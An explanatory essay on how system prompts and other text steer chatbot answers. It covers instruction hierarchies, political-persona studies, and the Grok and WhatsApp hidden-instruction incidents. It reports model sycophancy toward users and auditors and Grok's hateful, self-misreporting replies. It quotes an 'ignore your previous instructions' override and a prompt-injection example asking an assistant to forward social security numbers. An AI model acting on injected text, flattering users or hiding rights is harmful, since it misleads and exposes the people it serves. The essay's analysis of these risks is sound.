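# How prompts steer what AI models say, and what users come to believe

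## How text in the prompt shapes a model's answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini put such a model behind a chat window, where a person types a question and the model writes a reply. The reply depends on the question and on other text that the product places around it. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it writes its answer, whoever wrote it. Steering a model means changing its output by changing the prompt, without changing the model itself.

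Companies routinely steer chatbots, mostly for ordinary reasons. A recipe app needs answers about cooking, and a tutoring service needs hints instead of solutions. But the person reading the answer often sees only a small part of the prompt, so they can't easily tell which features of the answer come from the model and which come from someone's instructions. How much this matters depends on how much the unseen text can change the answer and how much the answer then influences what the reader believes.

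### One token at a time

Before a model can process text, software cuts the text into tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, according to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds. Writing t₁, t₂ and so on for the tokens of the reply:

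P(reply | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × P(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

The vertical bar means "given". The whole prompt appears after the bar in every factor, so a sentence anywhere in the prompt can affect every token of the reply.

Because each token is a random draw, the same prompt can produce "yes" on one run and "no" on the next. A claim that some text steers a model is therefore a claim about frequencies, and researchers have to run the same question many times to test it. Early tokens also constrain later ones. If the reply opens with "Yes", the likeliest continuation is a case for yes, so a modest change in the odds of the first word can turn a whole paragraph around. (Many current models write out a stretch of reasoning before the reply. Those tokens condition the reply too, and OpenAI shows them to users at most in summary.)

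### What the window holds

The context window is the stretch of text that a model can take in at once. Its length has a fixed limit in tokens. In a current chatbot it can hold the following, with the ranks that OpenAI assigns:

| Text in the window | Who writes it | Does the user normally see it? | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message | OpenAI | No | Above developers and users |
| Developer message | The firm that builds the app | No | Above users |
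| The user's question and earlier messages | The user | Yes | Below developers |
| The model's earlier replies | The model | Yes | None |
| Web pages, files and other tool results | Anyone | Sometimes | None, unless an instruction with authority grants it |
| Stored memories from past chats | The product or the user | It varies | That of the message that carries them |

Here, "system prompt" covers the first two rows together and means the standing instructions that a company or developer places before the user's messages, usually out of the user's sight. These can be long. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) collected 407 system prompts, and the 155 that belonged to chat assistants averaged 5,630 words. Outsiders had extracted or reconstructed most of the collection, so this figure is rough, but a user's ten-word question is plainly a small share of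 what the model receives.

OpenAI can insert its own system messages into a developer's application without the developer knowing. When a ChatGPT conversation outgrows the context window, the software drops part of it and prioritizes keeping the newest and most relevant material, and the user may not know which parts the model still has.

### Which instruction wins

With so many authors in one window, instructions will sometimes collide. Early chat models had no firm way of settling this. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) that models often gave a developer's system prompt the same priority as text from strangers, which left them open to anyone who wrote "ignore your previous instructions". Their remedy was to train models on a ranking. OpenAI's present version runs system, developer, user, tool. (The company revised the *Model Spec* in August 2026;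 the main changes that OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list concern teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do, and leave the ranking alone.)

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the rule an exact form. Start with B₀, the set of all possible replies. Let C₁ be the replies that satisfy the highest-ranking instructions, C₂ those that satisfy the next, and so on down. At each step:

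Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some reply lies in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

Suppose a developer writes a message telling the model to act as a maths tutor and not to give away answers. If a pupil asks for only the answer, the model can't follow both instructions, so it should follow the developer's and offer a hint. If the pupil instead asks for help in French, the model should follow both by giving hints in French.

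To train this behaviour, Guo and colleagues set one model to attack another. The attacker writes a low-ranking message designed to make the defender break a high-ranking rule, then revises it based on the defender's reply. A short Python script checks whether each reply kept the rule, and the training rewards replies that did. Some tasks penalise the defender for refusing harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise score well. Across 16 tests, this training raised the share of correct behaviour in GPT-5-Mini from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Training thus gives the model a strong tendency to follow the ranking, but a determined writer of low-ranking text can still sometimes get past it.

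Developers also haven't settled how many ranks there should be. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that models learn fewer than five fixed ranks, and that nobody yet knows whether they can handle arbitrarily many. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes five, including a separate rank for users' stored configurations. That rank is above the user's current message, so an old setting would override a new request that conflicts with it.

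In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic, which makes Claude, says the model should treat an operator (a business that deploys it) roughly as an employee treats a manager. Claude should follow odd-looking instructions if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them. For example, an airline might forbid its chatbot to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers do not take its remarks as a forecast of delays. Claude should treat instructions inside documents, emails and search results as information with no authority of their own.

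Both companies designed these rankings largely for safety, and the rankings do protect users from malicious web pages. They also mean that when the system prompt and the user disagree, the model generally follows the system prompt, which the user cannot see.

Anthropic and OpenAI both limit how prompts can steer their models. Anthropic lets operators restrict and adjust what Claude does but not turn it against the basic interests of the people it is talking to. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats a promise never to use system messages in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose. The promise covers only OpenAI's own products; the company encourages outside developers to follow the same principle but does not require it. OpenAI also treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override because, it argues, an explicit instruction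 keeps the change transparent. That reasoning works well when the user gives the instruction, but a developer can also give it, and then only the developer can see the change.

### Context, instructions and constraints

Text added to a prompt can serve different purposes. Google Cloud's template for prompt writers has separate blocks for persona, instructions, constraints and context, and a similar division is useful for thinking about steering. Context supplies information, instructions set a role, goal or stance, and constraints rule out certain content or forms.

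If a prompt contains only the question "Should I buy the extended warranty on my new washing machine?", a model will probably compare the price with the chance of a breakdown and give a mild recommendation for or against buying it.

Now suppose the product runs a search and adds a page from a consumer magazine to the window. The page reports that most repairs cost less than the warranty. This is context that gives the model a new fact to reason from, so the answer will probably lean towards no. If the reply mentions the magazine, the user can look it up.

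Suppose instead that the system prompt reads: "You are a sales assistant for an appliance shop. Encourage customers to take the warranty." This instruction changes the purpose of the reply but contains no information about washing machines. The model may arrange the same facts it would have used anyway into a case for buying the warranty.

The system prompt might instead contain constraints, such as "Do not discuss repair costs. Keep replies under sixty words." Neither is for or against the warranty, but the first prevents the model from giving the main reason to decline it, and the second leaves little room for other reasons. A user who reads the short, accurate reply has no sign that anything was left out.

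The categories can overlap. A shop could leave out the sales instruction and supply five pages in favour of warranties and none against, and this context would have the same effect as a stance. The distinction is still useful because each category calls for a different check: whether the information is true and complete, whose goal the reply serves, or what the reply leaves out. It also matters for training. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) split tasks into goals and constraints and found that OpenAI's and NVIDIA's training sets contained no cases in which two goals conflict, such as a system prompt that asks for a summary and a user who asks for a translation. When they trained two open models on such cases, the models followed the instruction hierarchy better across a wide range of tasks not included in the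 training.

Steering is the ordinary way to get useful work out of a general-purpose model. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises developers to be specific about the format and constraints they want, and compares Claude to a brilliant new employee who lacks context.

### How far added text can move an answer

Probability theory offers a way to reason about the size of the effect. For a given question:

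P(answer | added text, question) ∝ P(answer | question) × P(added text | question, answer)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". We get the probabilities by calculating the right-hand side for every possible answer, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one. The first factor is how likely the answer was before the text was added. The second is how often we would expect to see such text alongside that answer.

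With two possible answers, the arithmetic is easiest in odds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model answers "yes" to the warranty question 60% of the time, so the odds of yes are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Suppose also that a sentence like the magazine's about cheap repairs is four times as likely to appear alongside a "no" as alongside a "yes". Adding the magazine's sentence to the prompt then lowers the odds of yes to 1.5 × ¼ = 0.375, a probability of 0.375 / 1.375, or about 27%. The model now usually answers "no", even though the added sentence didn't tell it what to answer.

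The same sentence would have far less effect on a question where the model already strongly favors one answer. If a model answers "yes" 99% of the time, its odds of saying yes are 99 to 1. Cutting those odds to a quarter makes them 24.75 to 1, which is still about a 96% chance of yes. On this reading, steering should be easiest when the model was close to balanced between answers, which is often the case for questions with more than one defensible answer. A lean is a preference for one such answer over another that a prompt gives a model.

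The idea that models treat prompts in this way goes back to Xie and colleagues' *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). In their account a model learns during training to infer what kind of document it is in the middle of, and the prompt is its evidence. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put numbers to it. They asked a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, whether various statements were something it would say, after filling the prompt with up to 128 example exchanges in which the replies matched a persona, such as a psychopathic one. As the examples piled up, the chance of a matching answer rose slowly, then abruptly, then levelled off. An equation that adds the logarithm of the starting odds to the logarithm of the evidence reproduces this S-shape, provided that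 each further example counts for somewhat less than the one before. The equation's predictions correlated with the model's behaviour on held-out data at r = 0.98. (The researchers also altered the model's internal activity directly, which acted like a change in the starting odds.)

That very close fit is for small models, yes-or-no replies and prompts full of examples. The formula is only approximate for a one-line instruction in a system prompt, mainly because of how models are trained. A model that has only learned to predict text will continue a prompt the way such documents usually continue. Companies then train it further by reinforcement learning, which, as Guo and colleagues explain, rewards desirable replies instead of likely ones. "Recommend the warranty" changes the answer because training rewarded obedience, and the effect has little to do with how often that sentence appears next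 to a "yes" on the internet. One could always work backwards from the change in the answer to some likelihood ratio, but that would describe the effect without predicting anything.

The source of the text also matters. The same sentence may decide the answer when it comes from a developer's message but have no effect when it comes from a web page, and the formula doesn't account for this unless the message's label counts as part of the text. A subtler problem is that P(answer | question) is, strictly, an average over everything that could have appeared in place of the added text, while the baseline researchers can measure is the answer to a prompt with nothing added. So the formula is a fair guide to the effect of context, a loose guide to the effect of instructions, and of little use for a constraint that forbids an answer.

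### Explicit and hidden steering

Steering is explicit when the user wrote or can see the text that steers the model, and hidden when the user cannot see that text or does not know about it. The same sentence, "favour the cheaper option", is explicit steering if the user types it and hidden if a shop puts it in a system prompt that the user cannot see.

Companies that make a model or build products on it can steer its answers, mainly through the system prompt. Third parties can steer them by planting text in a web page, document or link that will end up in someone else's context window. Users steer constantly through how they phrase questions, the roles they assign and the preferences they save. Company steering is usually hidden and user steering is usually explicit, but a company can publish its system prompt, and a user can forget a saved preference that still shapes every reply.

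Pasted text is an awkward case. OpenAI gives the example of a user who copies in an article on productivity whose last line asks the assistant to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them. The words were on the screen, and the user sent them. But the user had not noticed them, so this counts as hidden steering by a third party. (OpenAI wants the model to point out the line and ask before doing anything.)

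Users may also know that a system prompt exists without knowing its contents. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, report that most providers keep their system prompts confidential and tell their models not to reveal them. Suspecting hidden steering does not help users much, because they cannot correct for a slant without knowing its direction. Neumann and colleagues add that users may mistake the effects of a system prompt for traits of the model itself.

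Publishing a system prompt shows users more of a model's instructions, but not always all of them. For five Claude models, Patsakis and colleagues compared the system prompt Anthropic had published with a version outsiders had leaked. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. Most of the difference was technical material about tools, and nobody outside the company can confirm that the leaked versions are accurate. Still, someone reading only the published prompt could not have known how much more there might be.

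Manipulation is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. Steering can be hidden without doing this. For example, the airline's rule about the weather is hidden but doesn't manipulate anyone.

### Measuring what happens to the reader

A prompt that changes a model's answer may not change what the user believes. Researchers usually test this by asking participants to rate a statement from 0 (disagree completely) to 100 (agree completely) before and after they use a chatbot. The difference between the two ratings is the belief shift.

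That number is hard to interpret on its own because people give slightly different ratings when asked twice, some try to please the experimenter, and thinking about a topic for ten minutes can change a view. So the researchers randomly assign participants to the steered chatbot or a control group, then subtract the control group's average change from the steered group's. Suppose the statement is "My city should close its centre to cars", and the average rating moves from 50 to 59 in the steered group and from 50 to 52 in the control group. The estimated effect of the steering is (59 − 50) − (52 − 50) = 7 points.

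How much of the 7 points is due to steering depends on what the control group did. If its members talked to the same model about the same topic without the steering text, the 7 points are due to the steering. This comparison also controls for any default slant, a tilt in a model's answers that comes from training and appears without any instruction to take sides, because both groups are exposed to it. If the control group talked about gardening or used no chatbot, the 7 points include the effect of whatever the participants learned from an ordinary conversation about traffic, and the part due to steering could be much smaller.

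Averages can also hide how far individual participants moved, and in which direction. When half the steered chatbots argue for the car ban and half against, the researchers have to count shifts in the direction of the prompt as positive, or the two halves will cancel out. And an average of 7 points could mean that everybody moved a little, or that one participant in ten moved by 70 and the rest not at all.

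Researchers need a separate question to find out whether participants noticed the steering. They do best to ask it after the final rating, because asking people whether the chatbot was biased may well lead them to change their rating.

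## How far system prompts move a model's political answers

Political questionnaires are a convenient way to measure how far a prompt can move a model's output, because the questions have several defensible answers and the scoring turns a set of answers into a position on a scale. Most models score as left-leaning and socially liberal when they aren't told to take a side. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) tested how far a system prompt could move models from that position.

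The test, run in May 2026, covered seven commercial models: four from American companies (OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and xAI's Grok 4.3) and three from Chinese ones (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview). Each model answered 70 questions in the style of 8values, an online political quiz, by choosing one of five labels from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The labels score from −2 to 2, and a weighted sum gives a position from 0 to 100 on each of four axes: economic (market to left), diplomatic (nation to world), government (authority to liberty) and society (tradition to progress).

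Each model took the questionnaire under 13 system prompts. One had no political content and served as the baseline. The other twelve each described a persona, a character with political views, in 70 to 250 words addressed to the model ("You believe..."). The personas covered four directions (economic left, economic right, socially libertarian, socially authoritarian) at three strengths. The strongest left-wing persona, for example, treats all wealth as structural theft. Ten runs of each combination of model and prompt gave 63,700 answers.

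### Splitting up the variance

Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. A variance decomposition divides that spread among the things the researchers changed, here the model and the system prompt. Suppose two models get these invented scores on the economic axis:

| | Left persona | No persona | Right persona | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 12 | 54 |
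| Model B | 84 | 66 | 30 | 60 |
| Average | 87 | 63 | 21 | 57 |

The six scores average 57. Subtracting 57 from each score, squaring the results and adding them up gives a total of 4,662. Replacing each score with its column's average and repeating the calculation gives the prompt's part, which is 4,464, or 96% of the total. Doing the same with row averages gives the model's part, which is 54, or 1%.

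The remaining 144, or 3%, is the interaction between model and prompt. Model A averages 3 points below the overall average. If both models responded to the personas the same way, Model A would score 84 under the left persona and 18 under the right one. It scores 90 and 12 because it moves further in both directions than Model B does. A real experiment would also have a remainder for differences between repeated runs.

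In the real data, the system prompt explained 88% of the variance on the economic axis, 92% on the diplomatic axis, 93% on the society axis and 96% on the government axis. The model explained less than 3% on every axis. The interaction between model and system prompt accounted for 8% on the economic axis and 5% on the society axis, several times the model's share. So the models differed much more in how they responded to a persona than in their average position.

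Under the strongest authoritarian persona, the average score on the government axis fell from about 56 to about 6, and all seven models crossed the midpoint. Averaged over the twelve personas, Kimi K2 moved furthest from its baseline, by 33 points on the economic and society axes combined, and DeepSeek moved least, by 24. A 228-word persona without political content moved DeepSeek by only 4 points, so length wasn't the cause. Stronger wording didn't always move a model further. Five of the seven gave less left-wing economic answers under the most radical left persona than under the middle-strength one.

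The models almost never refused in the main experiment, with only six refusals left after one retry, but the prompts required a label for every question. In a side test that allowed refusals, DeepSeek declined 5 of 420 questions (1.2%). Bućan and colleagues ran that test on no other model, so it gives little idea of how often Claude or GPT-5 would decline if allowed to.

### How much of the result is built in

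The researchers wrote the personas to span the political range, and they concede that this partly guarantees a large share for the prompt. They argue that the model's small share is a real finding, because it would have been larger if a model's answers had stayed the same whatever the persona.

This argument doesn't quite work. Suppose Model A scored 90, 60 and 30 in the table above, while Model B scored 60 under every persona. Both would average 60, so the model's share of the variance would be zero even though only Model A responds to the personas. That difference would count as interaction, which would make up half of the total variance. The model's share also shrinks automatically as the personas become more extreme, because more extreme personas increase the total variance. If the original table had only its "no persona" column, the model would explain all of the variance.

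The interaction was small and even DeepSeek moved a long way, which is better evidence that none of the seven models resisted. This supports the narrower conclusion that someone who controls the system prompt, and is willing to write a partisan one, can move any of these models across most of an axis. Companies rarely use radical manifestos as system prompts, so we can learn little from the percentages about how much ordinary system prompts slant political answers.

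System prompts probably can't move a model to every combination of political views equally well. In a follow-up, Bućan and colleagues wrote personas that combined an economic position with a social one. All seven models came closer to the left-progressive and right-traditional corners than to the left-traditional and right-progressive ones, by 6 to 13 points. The questionnaire could be causing this, since some of its questions count towards more than one axis. But Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, found something similar with the Political Compass Test, where no question counts towards both axes. They told eight open models to answer as left-wing authoritarians. In all but the smallest model, 74% of the economic answers pointed left, but only 48% of the social answers pointed towards authority, when chance would give 50%.

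The answer format may also exaggerate the movement. When a model has to pick one label, "neutral" is the only option for an answer like "it depends". At baseline, Qwen chose "neutral" 82% of the time and Gemini 6%. If a persona turns a neutral answer into a firm one, the change counts as political movement, although the neutral answer may not have reflected a political view.

### System prompts and user prompts

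By contrast, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Plasticity* that political system prompts had little effect on most of the models they tested. They asked 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom, such as whether the state should stop subsidizing art. One set of system prompts told the model to answer from the left or from the right. Another set added positions on nine topics, including gun control and healthcare. Neither set changed many answers in most models, including GPT-4.1.

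The researchers then moved the political slant into the user's message. Before each question, they placed four example questions on those topics with left-wing or right-wing answers. This produced much larger shifts, mainly on economic questions, and the shifts grew as the number of examples rose from one to nine.

The user prompts in this experiment steered the model better than the system prompts did, but their placement, their content or both could explain the difference. The system prompts contained instructions and descriptions, while the user prompts contained worked examples. Separating the two effects would require also testing the examples in the system prompt and the instructions in the user's message.

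The choice of models probably explains much of the disagreement with Bućan and colleagues, because a model that can't follow the instruction will appear politically stable. Most of the models in the early experiments were small ones that Bianchi and colleagues ran on their own machines. The newer GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano moved markedly under both kinds of prompt, as did one small model, Gemma 2. Debevc and colleagues also found that larger models separated the personas more clearly, while the smallest scored at chance whatever its persona.

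Some of the shifts in answers reported in *Political Plasticity* may not be political. When the researchers reversed the questions so that "yes" became the conservative answer, most models shifted more than before, and in the opposite direction from the one expected. The researchers suspect that the models' training data included similar questionnaires. Only Gemma 2 and the GPT-5 models behaved as they had before the reversal.

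A user can also steer a model without giving examples or meaning to steer it. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) used no system prompt but put one sentence before survey questions: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Without that sentence, six models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the 500 most partisan questions. With it, the figure fell to 14–43%. When the user was introduced as a progressive Democrat instead, the figure was 85–93%, a smaller shift from the original 70–77%. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

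The effects of a system prompt and a user's politics on a model's answers seem to add up. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave five models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona, then varied the information the models received about the user. The persona changed a model's starting position but had little effect on how far the user's stated opinion or political identity then moved it. Giving a chatbot a political persona therefore probably won't stop it from adjusting to its users.

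### Wording and language

Prompts can move political answers without mentioning a side. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 topics, such as immigration and public transport, in 16 languages. For every combination of model, language and topic, the model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten meant to be neutral. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell that model's passages in favour from its passages against, then used it to place the neutral ones between the two. This shows which side the "neutral" writing is closer to without relying on a definition of left and right.

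Most of the variance, 88%, was among the ten neutral passages that the same model wrote in the same language on the same topic, each from a different prompt. Language accounted for about 7% of the total, mostly in combination with topic, and everything to do with the model accounted for a little over 1%.

Wording explains only part of the 88%. Random choice of tokens contributes little, since turning it off barely changed the figure. The prompts also differed in what they asked for. One might request a news article on climate change with a focus on mitigation, and another a report that considers the economy. The classifier was also imprecise, as its scores on single passages correlated with human ratings at about 0.34, while two human raters correlated at 0.64. Amayuelas and colleagues calculate that effects of a prompt common to all the models make up at most 45% of the spread within a combination,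 which would be about 40% of all the variance. The three prompt features they deliberately varied explain only 6% of the spread. Answers to different prompts therefore vary far more than averages for different models or languages do, but exactly how much of this comes from wording is unknown.

The effect of language varies by topic. On public transport, neutral passages in Portuguese and Chinese were far apart, and the same language was closer to the "in favour" side in all 11 models. On other topics, the gap narrowed or reversed. Claude Opus 4.7 produced the only translation used for each prompt, so some of the effect may come from its choice of words.

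Politically loaded vocabulary has a more direct effect. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) swapped contested terms in a question without changing its substance. The swap reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of question pairs for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 4.2% for closed ones.

### Does a model have a fixed political position?

Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning seems to have little effect on a model's political answers. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave seven models three political questionnaires, one of them 8values, with ten introductions that differed in wording but not in meaning. Differences between models accounted for 90–98% of the variance, and differences in wording for less than 2%.

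Those figures are nearly the reverse of the ones Bućan and colleagues report, but both can be right because the studies tested different changes. One team varied neutral wording while keeping the model's role the same, and the other varied the role while keeping the wording of the questions the same. A model's political answers can stay stable under neutral instructions and still change when a prompt assigns it a different role.

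The evidence for a default slant is strong. Bućan and colleagues found that, at baseline, all seven models were on the progressive half of the society axis and six were on the economic left, with Grok slightly to the right. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues found that further training and the phrasing of the prompt can each shift a model's score.

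Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the slant is real but argue that part of it comes from models tailoring their answers to an imagined auditor. When they asked the models who was probably asking, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When they asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. However, introducing the user as a student, a retiree or an ordinary American moved the answers less than a tenth as far as introducing a conservative Republican. The slant therefore doesn't depend on the model taking the user for an academic.

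The persona experiment shows that a model's default slant is a poor guide to what it will say once someone has given it a role. Models may still have politics of their own, since people asked to fill in a questionnaire as a hardline authoritarian, and then as a radical libertarian, would also produce scores that depended mostly on the role.

This is a problem for audits that query a model directly, without the system prompt of the product people use. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) argues more generally that scores from direct access to a model may not hold for the chatbot built on it. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested six deployed assistants, using simulated users who revealed their politics in small talk before asking a political question. Claude declined to answer most users, though it engaged more with conservatives.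 Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers.

This kind of audit measures answers closer to the ones users receive, but it can't show whether a slant comes from training or from the system prompt. To find out, an auditor would have to ask the same questions with and without the deployed system prompt, which most companies keep confidential.

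## Grok, Meta's WhatsApp assistant and the instructions companies give chatbots

Most companies keep their system prompts confidential, so much of the public evidence about them comes from accidents. The best known involve Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Another accident, in October 2026, exposed instructions for the support chatbot of Meta's WhatsApp.

### Grok in May 2025

Grok has an account on Musk's social network X, where it replies to users who mention it. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a debunked claim about the persecution of white farmers, in reply to unrelated questions. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, one user asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, and another asked about a baseball player's salary. CNBC's journalists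 got similar replies when they tried it.

xAI explained itself on 16 May. It said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on the 14th, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever did it had got around the company's review process. xAI restored the earlier prompt, The Decoder reported, and promised stricter reviews and a team to watch Grok's replies around the clock. It also began publishing its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, the company blamed the same change for a reply in which Grok doubted that the Nazis had killed six million Jews.

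xAI had offered a similar explanation three months before. In February 2025, Grok briefly suppressed sources that described Musk and President Donald Trump as spreading misinformation, and xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval. The company didn't name the person behind the May change, so outsiders have only its word that the change was unauthorized. The effect on Grok's output is better established, because many users posted the replies and journalists reproduced them.

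### Grok in July 2025

Secondary accounts often confuse the May episode with a worse one in July. Neumann and colleagues, for example, write that xAI blamed "unauthorized changes" for the July replies. In its July statement, xAI blamed a faulty update and did not call it unauthorized. Engadget quotes the statement at length in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

According to xAI, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code that fed into the Grok account restored old instructions on how to interpret users' posts. The next day, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without being asked for anything of the kind. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

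To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. It blamed three lines in Grok's instructions. One was a description of Grok as telling it like it is and being unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another was an instruction to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply. The third was to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

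None of the three lines mentions Jews, Hitler or any political topic, and an employee who reviewed them before release could easily have thought they were harmless. According to xAI, the lines made Grok put engaging the user ahead of its values and reinforce whatever leanings were already in the thread. The hateful content came largely from users' posts, and the company's instructions made Grok more likely to match it. Musk said at the time that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", which fits this explanation.

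The prompt is probably only part of the cause. The programmer Ian Bicking, whose comment the software developer Willison (2026) quotes, objected that a small change to a system prompt can't push other companies' models into racism and Nazism, so xAI must have been laxer about safety in general. His claim is hard to assess without putting the same three lines into other models, because removing a line from Grok's prompt can show only that it mattered in Grok, not that it would have the same effect on a model with different training. Bućan and colleagues did find that all seven models they tested took on extreme political personas and almost never refused, but ticking "strongly agree" on a questionnaire is much less extreme than praising Hitler.

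### Why Grok's own explanation was weak evidence

During the May episode, CNBC asked Grok whether xAI had programmed it to promote "white genocide". Grok answered that xAI had not, and that its own purpose was to provide factual, helpful and safe responses. xAI contradicted this answer in a statement two days later.

Grok generated the denial, like any other reply, from the text in its context window, not from a record of who had edited its prompt. A model can often recite its current system prompt, but it normally has no copy of earlier versions, so it can't detect changes. The company may also have instructed it to keep the prompt confidential. Models learn in training what an AI company's chatbot is supposed to say about its purpose, so a reassuring answer is likely whatever the prompt contains.

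A chatbot's admission isn't much better evidence than its denial. In July 2025, a subscriber to Grok 4 Heavy, a $300-a-month version, asked to see its system prompt and received an error message. The subscriber then asked whether the prompt contained explicit instructions not to reveal it, and Grok answered "Yes." Willison first reported this as a sign of new secrecy, then added that a display fault could have hidden the text. Grok might also have found the ordinary Grok 4's prompt on the web, in which case any parts it recited weren't from its own prompt.

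Web searches distorted Grok's account of itself in other ways that month. When users asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the internet, found the jokes about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its name. When they asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's posts, apparently because it identified xAI as its maker and tried to align its answer with the company. xAI fixed both problems by adding lines to the prompt that instructed Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI, and to distrust outside sources about its own identity.

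Experiments on a chatbot's output are more reliable than interviews with it. xAI's ablations compared replies with and without particular lines of the prompt, although the company was testing its own product. CNBC reproduced the May replies without needing access to the prompt, which showed that the problem was still there when someone else asked.

### What Meta's chatbot was supposed to leave out

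On 19 October 2026, WIRED reported that WhatsApp's help pages had contained hidden instructions for a chatbot. Redact, a company that sells software for deleting personal data online, had found them on 8 October. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026), by Redact's founder, describes the discovery. Redact read all 545 pages linked from WhatsApp's help centre and found 102 blocks of hidden text on 80 of them. The text was in the pages' code but never appeared on screen.

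One block of hidden text was about users who want to delete their account but have lost their phone or number. WhatsApp allows deletion only in the app on the user's main phone. The visible page said WhatsApp deletes a deactivated account after 30 days and generally deletes an inactive one after 120 days, or 365 in the United States. The hidden text repeated these periods and added: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." It also told the chatbot not to suggest that WhatsApp could delete the account manually or recommend using another phone with an active number.

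A second block of instructions, on the page about reporting and blocking, applied once a user mentioned lawyers, courts or legal action. From then on, the chatbot was not to cite WhatsApp's terms or privacy policy, discuss the company's liability or refer to privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR, even if the user raised them. It was to suggest that the user consult a lawyer.

WhatsApp told WIRED that the instructions were for the chatbot that answers messages to WhatsApp Support, and that a bug, since fixed, had put them in the help pages. A spokesperson said the company wanted its support chatbots to focus on advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice." WhatsApp had already removed the text by then: both blocks were still there late on 15 October, and all 102 were gone by the early hours of the 18th. Redact has a commercial interest in stories about how hard it is to delete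 data, but anyone can check the Internet Archive's copies of the account-deletion page, which show the hidden text there on 9 October and gone on the 18th.

WhatsApp's explanation is fairly convincing for the second block. A chatbot that misstates the law can mislead people and create trouble for the company, and a referral to a lawyer is a reasonable alternative. The explanation is less convincing for the first block, because telling someone that a regulator exists requires no legal interpretation. WhatsApp's European privacy policy already informs users of their right to complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission or another authority, as The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) points out. The GDPR guarantees that right in Article 77, and the right to have personal data erased in Article 17.

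Redact read the instructions but not the chatbot's answers, so nobody outside Meta knows whether the chatbot followed the instructions. It is also unclear how much difference they would have made, because the visible part of the deletion note didn't mention regulators either, and a chatbot that relied on the page might have left regulators out anyway. Nobody has measured what users came to believe or counted the people who waited when they would otherwise have complained.

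### Why an omission is harder to notice

Anyone who read Grok's May replies could tell that something was wrong, because a question about television had produced an answer about South Africa. A locked-out WhatsApp user who received accurate waiting periods had no sign that advice about complaining to a regulator was missing. Only a user who already knew that they could complain to one would notice the omission, and that user needed the advice less.

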